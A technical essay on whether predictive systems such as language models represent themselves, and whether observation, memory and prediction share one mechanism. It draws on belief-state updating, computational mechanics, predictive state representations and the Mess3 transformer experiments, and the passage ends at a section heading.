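# Self-models in predictive systems, and whether observation, prediction and memory are one operation

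## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given "The cat sat on the", the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate routine draws one of them, say "mat", and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next round. After a few rounds, much of the model's input is text that the model itself produced.

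A predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities to its next input given the inputs so far. A language model is one example. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy ask two questions about predictors. The first is whether a system trained only to predict its input may come to represent itself. The second is whether observing, remembering and predicting are separate activities or can be a single process that takes in the present input, keeps what matters about earlier ones and anticipates the next.

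The questions look unrelated as long as the predictor only watches. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, write prediction as a conditional probability:

$$P(X_{t+1} = x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In the formula, everything observed so far is to the right of the conditioning bar, and the forecast is to the left. Nothing in the formula refers to the predictor until the predictor's outputs are fed back as inputs. Some of the entries on the right are then its own earlier choices.

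Ortega and colleagues use a toy problem to show how a model can mistake its own choice for evidence. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can infer that the prize is there and correctly predict a prize with probability 1. When the model has to choose, it has no information about the boxes, so it picks each with probability 1/2. If it picks box 1 and this choice enters the record just as the expert's did, the same calculation again gives a prize with probability 1, but the right answer is 1/2. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew its location, whereas the model picked without knowing.

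The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(*a*). An intervention changes the probabilities of what follows from the action but not of what came before it. If θ is the location of the prize, then P(θ | do(*a*)) = P(θ) = 1/2. To apply this rule, a predictor needs to separate the entries it produced from those that came from outside.

The problem arises only when a hidden fact guided the people in the training data and the model lacks that fact. If the location of the prize is visible, the two calculations agree. A model writing a story also makes no mistake by conditioning on its own words, since it is only sampling from its distribution over stories. When the error does occur, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that further training on the correct distribution removes it. Still, a predictor that acts has a use for at least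 one fact about itself, namely which parts of its past it produced.

### How a language model computes a prediction

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "large language model" broadly, for large transformer-based models that process language, code, images or commands to other software. The transformer is the network design that nearly all of these systems share, and text-only models are enough to explain it.

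Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write layer ℓ in two steps (leaving out a rescaling operation):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

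The running sum *h* is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, in the residual stream and elsewhere.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

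In a model that generates text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The keys and values of old tokens therefore stay the same as the text grows, and the software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The model could recompute everything in the cache from the text, but the cache holds intermediate results of the computations that produced earlier predictions, not just the words. A later position can thus, in principle, retrieve traces of those predictions.

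The cache does not record who wrote a token. Sampling happens outside the network, so a token typed by a person produces the same keys and values as it would if the model had sampled it. Chat software marks whose turn it is, but a developer can insert text into the model's turn. If a model distinguishes its own text from other text, it must do so using the text and its own computations over it.

Next-token training adjusts the network's weights (its learned numbers) to raise the probability of the token that came next, across a very large body of text. The result is a base model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, stress that this text is fixed, so the model's outputs during training don't affect what arrives next. They argue that it therefore has no incentive to recognise its outputs or to model their consequences.

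Developers then usually train the base model further to act as an assistant, and the result is called a post-trained model. This later stage typically trains only the assistant's side of a dialogue, and it may favour answers that succeed at a task or win human approval, regardless of how likely they are as text. Strictly speaking, "trained only to predict" therefore describes only base models, and a self-model in a post-trained system could come from the later training. Text is on-policy when a model reads it in the same context where the model generated it.

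### Entropy and surprise

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the surprise is 0.69 nats if the first token arrives and 1.39 if either of the others does. Entropy is the average surprise that the model expects:

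$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v = 0.5 \times 0.69 + 0.25 \times 1.39 + 0.25 \times 1.39 \approx 1.04 \text{ nats}$$

With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy drops to about 0.11 nats. If one of the unlikely tokens appears, its surprise is 4.6 nats. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before the token arrives, whereas surprise depends on which token arrives. Next-token training minimises average surprise over the training text.

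Comparing average surprise with average entropy could also give a model a clue to which text is its own, without any label. The two averages are close over a long text when each token is sampled from the model's own probabilities, but they generally differ when another writer supplies the tokens. The clue is imperfect because a passage the model has memorised also brings little surprise, and software that sharpens the probabilities before sampling distorts the comparison.

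### What "self-model" can mean

Researchers use the word "self-model" for things that can occur separately. One is a stored self-description, meaning the facts a system holds about itself in the same way it holds other facts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. The answer does not depend on inspecting the network, so a network of another design trained on the same sentence would give the same answer and be wrong. A system with a stored self-description may be unable to predict its own answers or detect anything about its current state.

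A model of own behaviour is an internal state that lets a system predict its own outputs, including outputs in situations it is not in. For example, a chess program might have a slow search procedure and a small network that has learned to predict which move the search would choose in any position. This program has a model of its own behaviour, but it stores no facts about what it is and has no representation of what its search is currently doing.

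A system has a model of its own processing if it internally represents its own current states or computations and can use that representation. A weather program would have one if it kept a running average of its recent errors and widened its forecast ranges when that average rose. It could do this without storing a description of itself or being able to predict what it would output tomorrow.

Some cases are borderline. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that a system could make accurate first-person statements with no introspective mechanism by looking up a record of its own past behaviour. The record is a stored self-description. It would support a model of the system's own behaviour only if the system could also use it to forecast its outputs in situations the record does not cover.

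*Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* (Venter, 2018) draws a related distinction between the self as object and the self as subject. In its example, someone reaches for a coffee mug while watching the movement in a mirror. The mirror shows them the self as object, because it gives information they could have about anybody, and they could mistake someone else's arm for their own. Their sense of the arm's position and movement concerns the self as subject, because it gives information only about them. A stored self-description is like the view in the mirror, and a system's model of its own processing is closer to the felt position of the arm, though the comparison leaves open whether a machine feels anything.

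The mirror also raises the question of privileged access. A system has privileged access if it can know its own states or behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. Accuracy alone does not show this, because the outsider might be equally accurate. Some researchers use "introspection" for a model's predictions of its own answers, while Lindsey prefers "self-modeling" for those and keeps "introspection" for access to internal states.

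### What "one operation" can mean

The claim that observing, remembering and predicting are one operation is ambiguous too. It may mean that a single state determines all three. For example, if a coin has an unknown bias and every bias was equally likely at the start, then after 7 heads in 10 tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so the counts of heads and tails are all that anyone needs to remember. The counts also determine what the observations indicate about the coin and what to expect next. But one clerk could keep the counts and another could calculate the forecasts, without either being trained, so the shared state doesn't imply a shared mechanism or a shared objective. Belief states (probability distributions over the hidden states of a source, given everything observed so far) and causal states (classes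 of pasts that give the same probabilities for the future) extend the idea to more complex sources.

A second meaning is that the three activities serve the same objective, in that training adjusts all of them to reduce one number, called the loss. A robot might have a network for its camera, a separate memory store and a network for forecasts, and its designers might tune all of these parts to reduce a single prediction error. The parts would still hold different states and work in different ways. Predictive processing, the theory that Venter discusses, is by itself a claim about the objective. It holds that the brain works to minimise the difference between predicted and actual input. To do this, the brain must model the causes of that input, including the agent's own body.

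The claim may instead be that a single physical process performs observation, prediction and memory. For example, a computer can use one multiplication circuit to filter an image, then search a database, then compute a forecast, even though these tasks need not share any state or objective.

A more interesting candidate is the induction head, an attention head in transformers that continues repeated sequences. Barez and colleagues explain it with the sequence A B C A B, where the likely next token is C. An earlier head has written a trace of each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. When B appears again, the induction head searches for a position with that trace, finds C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. The head uses the present token to look up a past one, and the token it retrieves is the prediction. This is "one operation" in the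 strong, mechanical sense, but only for continuing repeated patterns.

For base models, the same-objective claim is true almost by construction, because training sets every weight in the network using one loss. We therefore learn little from it about the other two claims, which require evidence from inside the network.

### Probing, steering and patching

Probing tests whether a property *y* of a network's inputs can be read from its activations *h*. The experimenter records *h* for many inputs and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict *y* from *h*. A linear probe has the form ŷ = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned and *g* converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from the activations.

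A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. The activations may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property or, if it is flexible enough, computing the property itself. For example, a probe that separates a model's own text from other text might be detecting a habit of style. Even if it detects authorship, that information might have no effect on the model's output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, likewise warns that it is not obvious what one may infer from a successful probe.

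One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. Barez and colleagues call the difference selectivity. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe simply learned the task itself, but it is still evidence only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, an experimenter can delete the direction the probe relies on from *h* and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A change suggests that the information mattered, provided the deletion did no other damage. If nothing changes, the model may still use the information, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

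Steering tests whether changing an activation changes behaviour. The experimenter adds a vector *v* to the activations during a run, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common way to find *v* is to average the activations over inputs that show some behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that do not. If the output shifts as expected, *v* has a causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues caution that the vector may alter several features at once, or produce the behaviour through pathways unrelated to the supposed mechanism. They also caution that a vector found on one kind of text may fail on another. Lindsey uses the term "concept injection" for steering with the vector of a known concept to test self-reports.

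Patching tests whether moving an activation from one run to another carries an effect with it. The experimenter might run a model on a question about France and on the same question about Italy, copy the activations at one layer and position from the French run into the Italian one, and let the rest of the computation proceed. With *M* for a measure of the output, such as the difference in score between "Paris" and "Rome", the effect of the patched components *S* on input *x* is

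$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $\tilde h_S$ stands for the copied activations. If the Italian run now favours "Paris", those activations carried information that the later layers use. The copied values are ones that the network itself produced, which avoids the arbitrary strengths of steering, but the mixture of two runs may still be a state that no ordinary input would cause. The result also depends on where the experimenter patches: a null result at one layer and position leaves open that the information travels by another route.

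## How a single state can hold memory, prediction and observation

The counts of heads and tails in the coin example could serve as both memory and forecast because the coin's bias never changed. Most sources of data change as they run. A hidden Markov model describes such a source with a set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step the source emits a token and then moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The procedure for tracking this kind of source provides the best case for calling observation, memory and prediction one operation.

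### The update, worked through

Take a source with two hidden states, A and B, that emits only 0s and 1s. In state A it emits a 1 with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.2. After each token it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. These probabilities define two labelled transition matrices, *T*(0) and *T*(1). The entry of *T*(*x*) in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a source in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. For example, a source in A emits a 1 and stays in A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

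$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.18 \\ 0.04 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.02 \\ 0.16 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

A predictor that knows the matrices but cannot see the states keeps a belief state *b*, a row of probabilities for A and B given everything observed so far. Two formulas then do all the work:

$$p(x) = b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}, \qquad b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

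The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up the entries. The formula on the left gives the probability that the next token is *x*, and the formula on the right gives the new belief after *x* arrives. The denominator on the right, which makes the new probabilities sum to one, is the probability given by the formula on the left. An observer who divides by it to update their belief has therefore also calculated how likely *x* was.

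Suppose the predictor starts with even odds, *b* = (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by *T*(1) gives (0.38, 0.17), which sums to 0.55, the probability of a 1. If a 1 arrives, dividing by 0.55 gives the new belief (0.691, 0.309). The same update can be done in two stages. First, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the source was in A when it emitted the token from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55 = 0.818. Then, allowing for a possible switch lowers the probability that the source is in A now to 0.818 × 0.8 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.691. The next forecast for a 1 is 0.691 × 0.9 + 0.309 × 0.2 = 0.684. The normalising constant, 0.55, also gives the surprise of the token that arrived, −ln 0.55 = 0.60 nats.

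The predictor keeps only its belief, with no list of past tokens, but the belief still reflects their order. The order of the tosses made no difference in the coin example. Here, the forecast for another 1 is 0.432 after a 1 and then a 0, but 0.601 after a 0 and then a 1.

Even so, calling this "one operation" is slightly too strong. *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* (Downey, Hefny and Gordon, 2017) distinguishes filtering, which updates the belief with a new observation, from prediction, which projects the belief forward without one. Prediction uses the sum *T*(0) + *T*(1) in place of the matrix for one token. Right after the first 1, for instance, it gives a probability of 0.630 that the token after next will be a 1. Filtering can also skip the division. If the predictor keeps (0.38, 0.17) as it is and multiplies by *T*(0) when a 0 arrives, it gets (0.0576, 0.1164).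 The two entries are in the right proportion, and their sum, 0.174, is the probability of the whole sequence 1, 0. Observing and forecasting are thus separate calculations on the same state, although the one-step forecast can always be recovered from the totals that filtering produces.

The predictor also needs the matrices, and storing them is a kind of memory too. Without them, its belief would have to cover the unknown matrices, as it covered the unknown bias of the coin, and would become a distribution over possible sources as well as over states.

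### The smallest memory that predicts as well as the whole past

A belief state presupposes a list of hidden states. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with the limits of prediction, begins with the observable sequence instead. It puts two pasts in the same class if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\epsilon(\overleftarrow{x}) = \{\, \overleftarrow{x}' : P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}') = P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}) \,\}$$

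The left-pointing arrow marks a past and the right-pointing arrow marks a future. Each class is a causal state, and the causal states together with their labelled transition probabilities make up the epsilon-machine of the source. The current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state, so a predictor that starts in a known state can update it with certainty after each token. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) uses "causal" in a weak sense, to mean a regular statistical succession of one kind of event after another, with no further causal mechanism required.

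*Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) gives a small example called the random insertion process. In the version with fair coins, the source tosses a coin and emits the result. If the result was a 1, it emits another 1 and starts again. If the result was a 0, it tosses a second time, emits that result, then emits a 1 and starts again. The epsilon-machine has three causal states, which we can call "first toss", "second toss" and "closing 1" after what the source is about to do. A predictor that keeps track of the current state needs no other information about the past.

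Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the complete past, and that no equally good memory is smaller. They also prove that any equally good memory of the same size groups pasts into the same classes, except possibly for pasts that have probability zero. They measure size by statistical complexity, *C*<sub>μ</sub>, which is the entropy of the causal states in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). The random insertion process spends 40% of its time at "first toss", 20% at "second toss" and 40% at "closing 1", so its statistical complexity is 1.52 bits.

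The proof of minimality relies on the fact that merging pasts with different futures makes prediction worse. The merged forecast is a blend of the separate forecasts, and a blend always has more entropy than its parts have on average. In the two-state source, a predictor that keeps only the last token forecasts a 1 with probability 0.684 or 0.387, and its average surprise is 0.93 bits. Without that token, it always forecasts a 1 with probability 0.55, and its average surprise rises to 0.99 bits. A memory that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore subdivide them but never mix them, so its state determines the causal state. Since a quantity calculated from another never has more entropy than the original, this memory is at least as large as the causal states.

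The result applies to predicting futures of every length. Predicting only the next token can require less memory. In the random insertion process, the states "first toss" and "second toss" both give a 1 with probability 1/2, so merging them would leave the next forecast unchanged and shrink the memory to 0.97 bits. But a 0 at the first toss leads to another toss, while a 0 at the second leads to a certain 1, so the merged memory could give a wrong forecast for the following token.

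For the same reason, a predictor that does as well as possible on the next token at every step has to track whatever matters for the whole future. Paul Riechers makes this point in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an AXRP podcast interview about applying the theory to neural networks, and credits it to a corollary by Shalizi and Crutchfield. The argument requires the predictor to carry everything forward in its state. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) make this an explicit condition in *Bridging State and History Representations*. A belief-like state must predict the next observation, and the next state must follow from the current state and the new observation alone. They add a condition about rewards, which matters only for systems that pursue them. They note that transformers are not designed to satisfy the updating condition, since they can look back at earlier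 tokens. Whether trained transformers represent belief states anyway has to be tested by experiment.

The smallest predictor can be far larger than the source. In the two-state source, the predicted probability that the next token is 1 falls between 0.575 and 0.733 if the last token was 1, and between 0.354 and 0.460 if it was 0. These ranges do not overlap, and each splits again according to the token before, and so on back through the sequence, so no two pasts of the same length give the same forecast. Perfect prediction therefore takes infinitely many causal states, arranged in a fractal pattern, even though two hidden states are enough to generate the data.

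Most of the distinctions between pasts make little difference to the forecast. If one predictor first saw a 1 and another first saw a 0, their forecasts differ by 0.30 at that point, but by only 0.006 after three more 1s. A predictor with limited precision could merge such pasts with almost no loss of accuracy. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems describe the ideal case, in which the probabilities are known exactly and do not change over time. Riechers considers belief updating more basic than the epsilon-machine for understanding neural networks, partly because it does not require a source whose statistics stay constant.

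### A state made of predictions

Predictive state representations use no hidden states. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, start from an infinite table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible future sequence, which they call a test. Each entry is the probability of that future given that history. In many systems, every column is a weighted sum of the same few columns, whose tests are called core tests. The state is the list of predictions for these core tests, which determine all the other predictions.

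For the two-state source, two core tests are enough: "the next token is 1" and "the next token is 0". The state is the pair *q* = (*p*(1), *p*(0)), written as a column, which starts at (0.55, 0.45). Each token has its own matrix, and the update has the form

$$q' = \frac{B_x\,q}{\mathbf{1}^{\top} B_x\,q}, \qquad B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.772 & -0.108 \\ 0.228 & 0.108 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.048 & 0.328 \\ -0.048 & 0.672 \end{pmatrix}$$

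The vector **1**<sup>⊤</sup> is a row of ones. When a 1 arrives, *B*₁*q* is (0.376, 0.174), the probabilities that the sequences 1, 1 and 1, 0 had before it arrived. They add up to 0.55, the forecast for that 1, and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.684, 0.316). These are the same forecasts as before, but the calculation doesn't use A or B.

Since the two entries always sum to one, the whole procedure shrinks to a rule for a single number *p*, the forecast for a 1:

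$$\text{after a 1:}\quad p' = 0.88 - \frac{0.108}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{after a 0:}\quad p' = 0.28 + \frac{0.048}{1-p}$$

The system's current forecast is its only memory of the sequence, so the same state serves as both memory and prediction. When a new token arrives, the system uses it to update the old forecast into a new one.

Observable operator models, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 1997, describe the same thing by treating each possible observation as an operator, a matrix like *B*₁ or *B*₀ that acts on the state. Singh and colleagues show that these models and predictive state representations are equally powerful for a system that an observer only watches. When the observer can also act, some observable operator models use a state made of predictions that all assume one fixed sequence of actions, and predictive state representations cover systems that these models cannot.

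*B*₁ and *B*₀ contain negative entries, so they cannot be matrices of probabilities of moving between hidden states. Allowing negative entries lets predictive states describe more systems. Singh and colleagues cite an example by Jaeger that needs a state of only three numbers but that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce.

The freedom causes trouble when the matrices are learned from data and are slightly wrong. Downey and colleagues report that learned models can produce negative probabilities or states that grow without bound. They also describe a problem that comes from using forecasts as memory. The usual learning method fits the matrices to states estimated from the training data, but a model in use has to work from states it calculated itself. Small errors lead it to states unlike any in the training data. Its forecasts from those states are worse, and they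 serve as its memory for the next step. To fix this, Downey and colleagues run the model on its own successive states during training and correct the errors that appear.

The size of a predictive state depends on how the rest of the system can read it. The figure *k* applies when every forecast is a weighted sum of the core predictions. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of bits in which only one bit is visible and the available actions rotate the ring or flip the visible bit. With 10 bits, a weighted-sum model needs 1,024 core tests, but a model that can combine predictions in more complicated ways needs only 11. Both models hold the same knowledge, so the count of numbers in a state is by itself a poor measure of how much the state remembers.

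Prediction and observation can also update the same predictive state through different mechanisms. Hefny, Marinho and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks*, built controllers for simulated robots that could not observe everything relevant about their surroundings. Each controller's state was a prediction of future observations given future actions, which the researchers treat as equivalent to a belief state. To update this state, an extension step uses a learned matrix to extend the prediction one time step further ahead, and a conditioning step then incorporates what actually happened. In the simplest version, the conditioning step is Bayes' rule, which the designers write in beforehand, so only the extension step is learned.

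### What an ideal predictor forgets

A causal state omits any detail of the past that makes no difference to the future. In the random insertion process, the ideal predictor can discard such a detail immediately. Starting from "first toss", the source reaches "closing 1" by emitting 1, or 0 and 0, or 0 and 1. What follows is the same in all three cases, so the predictor keeps no record of whether the token it has just read was a 0 or a 1.

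This separates memory for what happened from memory for what will matter, and an observation from its consequences. Ni and colleagues accordingly treat the ability to reconstruct the current observation from the state as a separate condition from the ability to predict the next one. Designers often train networks to do both, but a state can be perfect for prediction even if the current observation can't be reconstructed from it.

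A defender of the "one operation" view could reply that the example leaves out the questions people ask. Suppose someone sometimes interrupts the sequence to ask what the last token was, and the correct answer follows as part of the data. The last token would then help to predict the future, so the causal states would have to distinguish a 0 from a 1. By the same reasoning, an ideal predictor retains everything about the past that helps to predict later data.

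This reply succeeds, but it makes the claim depend on what we count as data. The state still excludes any detail that no later token depends on, even if a person might value that detail or a system might store it by accident. The mathematics establishes which memories prediction requires, but not that every memory a real system keeps is there for prediction.

### Storing more than the future shares

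Even the memory that prediction requires can be much larger than the overlap between past and future. Researchers measure that overlap by the excess entropy **E**, the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future. This is how much learning the past reduces uncertainty about the future, on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that **E** ≤ *C*<sub>μ</sub>, the amount an ideal predictor has to remember, and the two are often unequal.

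A lamp that is either red or green is enough to show this. At each step the lamp keeps its colour with probability 0.8 and changes it with probability 0.2. The current colour is all that matters for the future, so there are two causal states. Both are equally common, which makes the statistical complexity exactly 1 bit. Without any knowledge of the past, the next colour is also worth 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the current colour reduces this to 0.72 bits. Later colours depend on the past only through the next one, so they add nothing further to the overlap:

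$$C_\mu = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad \mathbf{E} = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

The predictor has to store a full bit to gain 0.28 bits of information about the future. If the lamp kept its colour with probability 0.51, the ideal predictor would still need the full bit, but **E** would be only about 0.0003 bits. At a probability of exactly 0.5, the current colour would not help predict later ones, and the memory could be empty. A predictor with limited capacity should drop the bit well before the probability reached 0.5, because it would lose almost nothing.

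*How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) calls the difference *C*<sub>μ</sub> − **E** crypticity and describes it as modelling overhead, meaning information that current prediction requires but the process must later erase. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) extends the idea to models larger than the minimum, where it measures the information a model's state shares with the past but does not pass on to the future. In the lamp example, the same state carries 1 bit about the past but only 0.28 bits about the future.

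The two-state source from the beginning is a more extreme case. Its past and future are connected only through the hidden state, which carries at most 1 bit, so **E** cannot exceed 1 bit. But every past leads to its own causal state, so the statistical complexity is infinite. The belief is still a single number, but perfect prediction would require storing it to an unlimited number of digits.

*Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) notes that optimal prediction and optimal retrodiction, which means inferring the past from what came afterwards, generally need different models, even for simple sources. The random insertion process, for example, is equally uncertain in both directions, at 0.6 bits per token. Crutchfield and colleagues calculate that predicting it takes three causal states and 1.52 bits of memory, while retrodicting it takes four states and 1.85 bits. A state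 that served both purposes would need 2.12 bits. The two sets of causal states share 1.25 bits, and *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) proves that this shared part always equals the excess entropy.

Retrodiction relies on evidence that arrives after the event, while recall relies on a record made at the time. The comparison therefore doesn't settle how a system should store its experiences, but it does count against assuming that a state built for forecasting is also the right one for reconstructing what happened.

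## Whether transformers carry out this update

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether next-token training produces belief states in transformers, even though attention gives them access to every earlier token. Most later work on the question builds on this experiment.

### The Mess3 experiment

The training data came from a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. An observer with no evidence has the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an A the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if a B follows, it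 becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The exact beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The filtering equations determine its shape, so the researchers could calculate it without examining a network.

They then trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, on sequences of these letters. The model received no information about the states or the probabilities. They recorded the activations after the last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear probe to predict the exact beliefs from them. The probe's outputs formed a close copy of the fractal.

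A probe that turns 64 numbers into three might produce a pattern by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they paired the activations with beliefs belonging to other sequences, the probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

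The Mess3 experiment shows that a linear map can extract the belief from the network, but it can't show that the network keeps anything beyond its next forecast. If *b*<sub>A</sub> is the belief in state A, the correct forecast for the letter A is 0.114 + 0.659*b*<sub>A</sub>. The belief can therefore be worked out from the forecasts, so any network that predicts Mess3 accurately has to contain it in some form.

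The researchers closed this gap with a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. The network had kept information about those later tokens. Distances between its representations followed distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31).

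No single layer held these beliefs, though, and the researchers could read them only after joining the activations of all the layers. They explain that the last layer only has to predict what comes next, so the network can drop the other information before then. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require the linear belief states that training produced here.

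### How attention can approximate a recurrent update

The exact update is recurrent, since it calculates each belief from the previous one and the new token. Attention reads all past positions in parallel, and the key-value cache keeps a separate entry for each instead of a running summary. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how the network arrives at its beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

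An attention head in the first layer adds up one vector for each position it can see. Each vector depends only on the token at that position and where it stands, so the head cannot adjust what one token contributes in the light of the others. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what belief updating becomes under this restriction. Their constrained belief starts from π, the belief without any evidence, and adds a separate correction for each token:

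$$\bar b_d = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} \big[\, P(S_d \mid x_{d-n}) - \pi \,\big]$$

Here *S<sub>d</sub>* is the hidden state at the current position *d*, and *x<sub>d−n</sub>* is the token *n* places back. Each bracket is the change in belief that this token would cause if it were the only one observed.

Older tokens count for less because the source may have moved since. Let *m* be the probability of moving to each of the other states. If an observer's probability for state A exceeds 1/3 by δ, then one step later, without new evidence, it exceeds 1/3 by

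$$\left(\tfrac13 + \delta\right)(1 - 2m) + \left(\tfrac23 - \delta\right)m - \tfrac13 = (1 - 3m)\,\delta$$

A token *n* places back should therefore have (1 − 3*m*)<sup>*n*</sup> times the influence of the newest one.

In one setting that the researchers studied, *m* is 0.15 and the source emits the matching letter with probability 0.6. Each step back then multiplies a token's influence by 0.55. A single A gives the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which differs from even odds by (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). If a B follows, the constrained belief is

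$$(0.333,\ 0.333,\ 0.333) + (-0.133,\ 0.267,\ -0.133) + 0.55\,(0.267,\ -0.133,\ -0.133) = (0.347,\ 0.527,\ 0.127)$$

The exact update gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The constrained version also gives too much weight to repetition. After three As in a row, the probability of state A should be 0.788, but the sum gives 0.827. It counts every A as new evidence, although a source that stays in one state tends to repeat itself. With the probabilities from the 2024 experiment, two As raise the figure to 1.29, although a probability can't exceed 1.

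The trained networks followed this scheme closely. The vectors that attention summed pointed in three directions, one for each letter, like the corners of the triangle. The attention weights shrank by a factor of about 1 − 3*m* with each step back and hardly depended on the letters themselves. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the exact one and resembled the constrained beliefs. The resemblance was close when the matching letter had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and weakened outside that range. The MLP then stretched and compressed this pattern into the exact beliefs at each position separately. Piotrowski and colleagues do not identify the function it computes.

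Their account also predicts when one attention head will fail. If *m* is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3*m* is negative, so a letter one place back is evidence against its matching state and a letter two places back is evidence for it. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this alternation. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Networks with two heads succeeded by using one head for odd distances and the other for even distances, with the two heads adding vectors that pointed in opposite directions. This result would be hard to explain if the fractals merely looked alike.

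Some details remain unexplained. The token embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction, and the correspondence with individual weights no longer holds when the first layer has many heads. Piotrowski and colleagues report that in deeper networks, later layers refine the constrained beliefs.

In the one-layer network, observation, memory and prediction use different components. The embedding takes in the token, the cache stores its key and value, attention combines the stored values, and the MLP and output layer turn the result into a prediction. Later positions cannot use the finished belief as memory, because attention reads only keys and values that the network computed before the MLP produced that belief. When the next token arrives, the network builds a new belief from the cache.

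A deeper network can read partial beliefs from earlier positions, but its last layer's output is still used only for the forecast. We could erase that output after every token without changing any later forecast, whereas a recurrent predictor would lose all its information about the past if we erased its belief. The evidence thus supports a shared quantity better than a shared mechanism. Even the shared quantity covers only what the network uses for its forecasts, because the cache also retains details that the belief leaves out.

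### Sources with several parts

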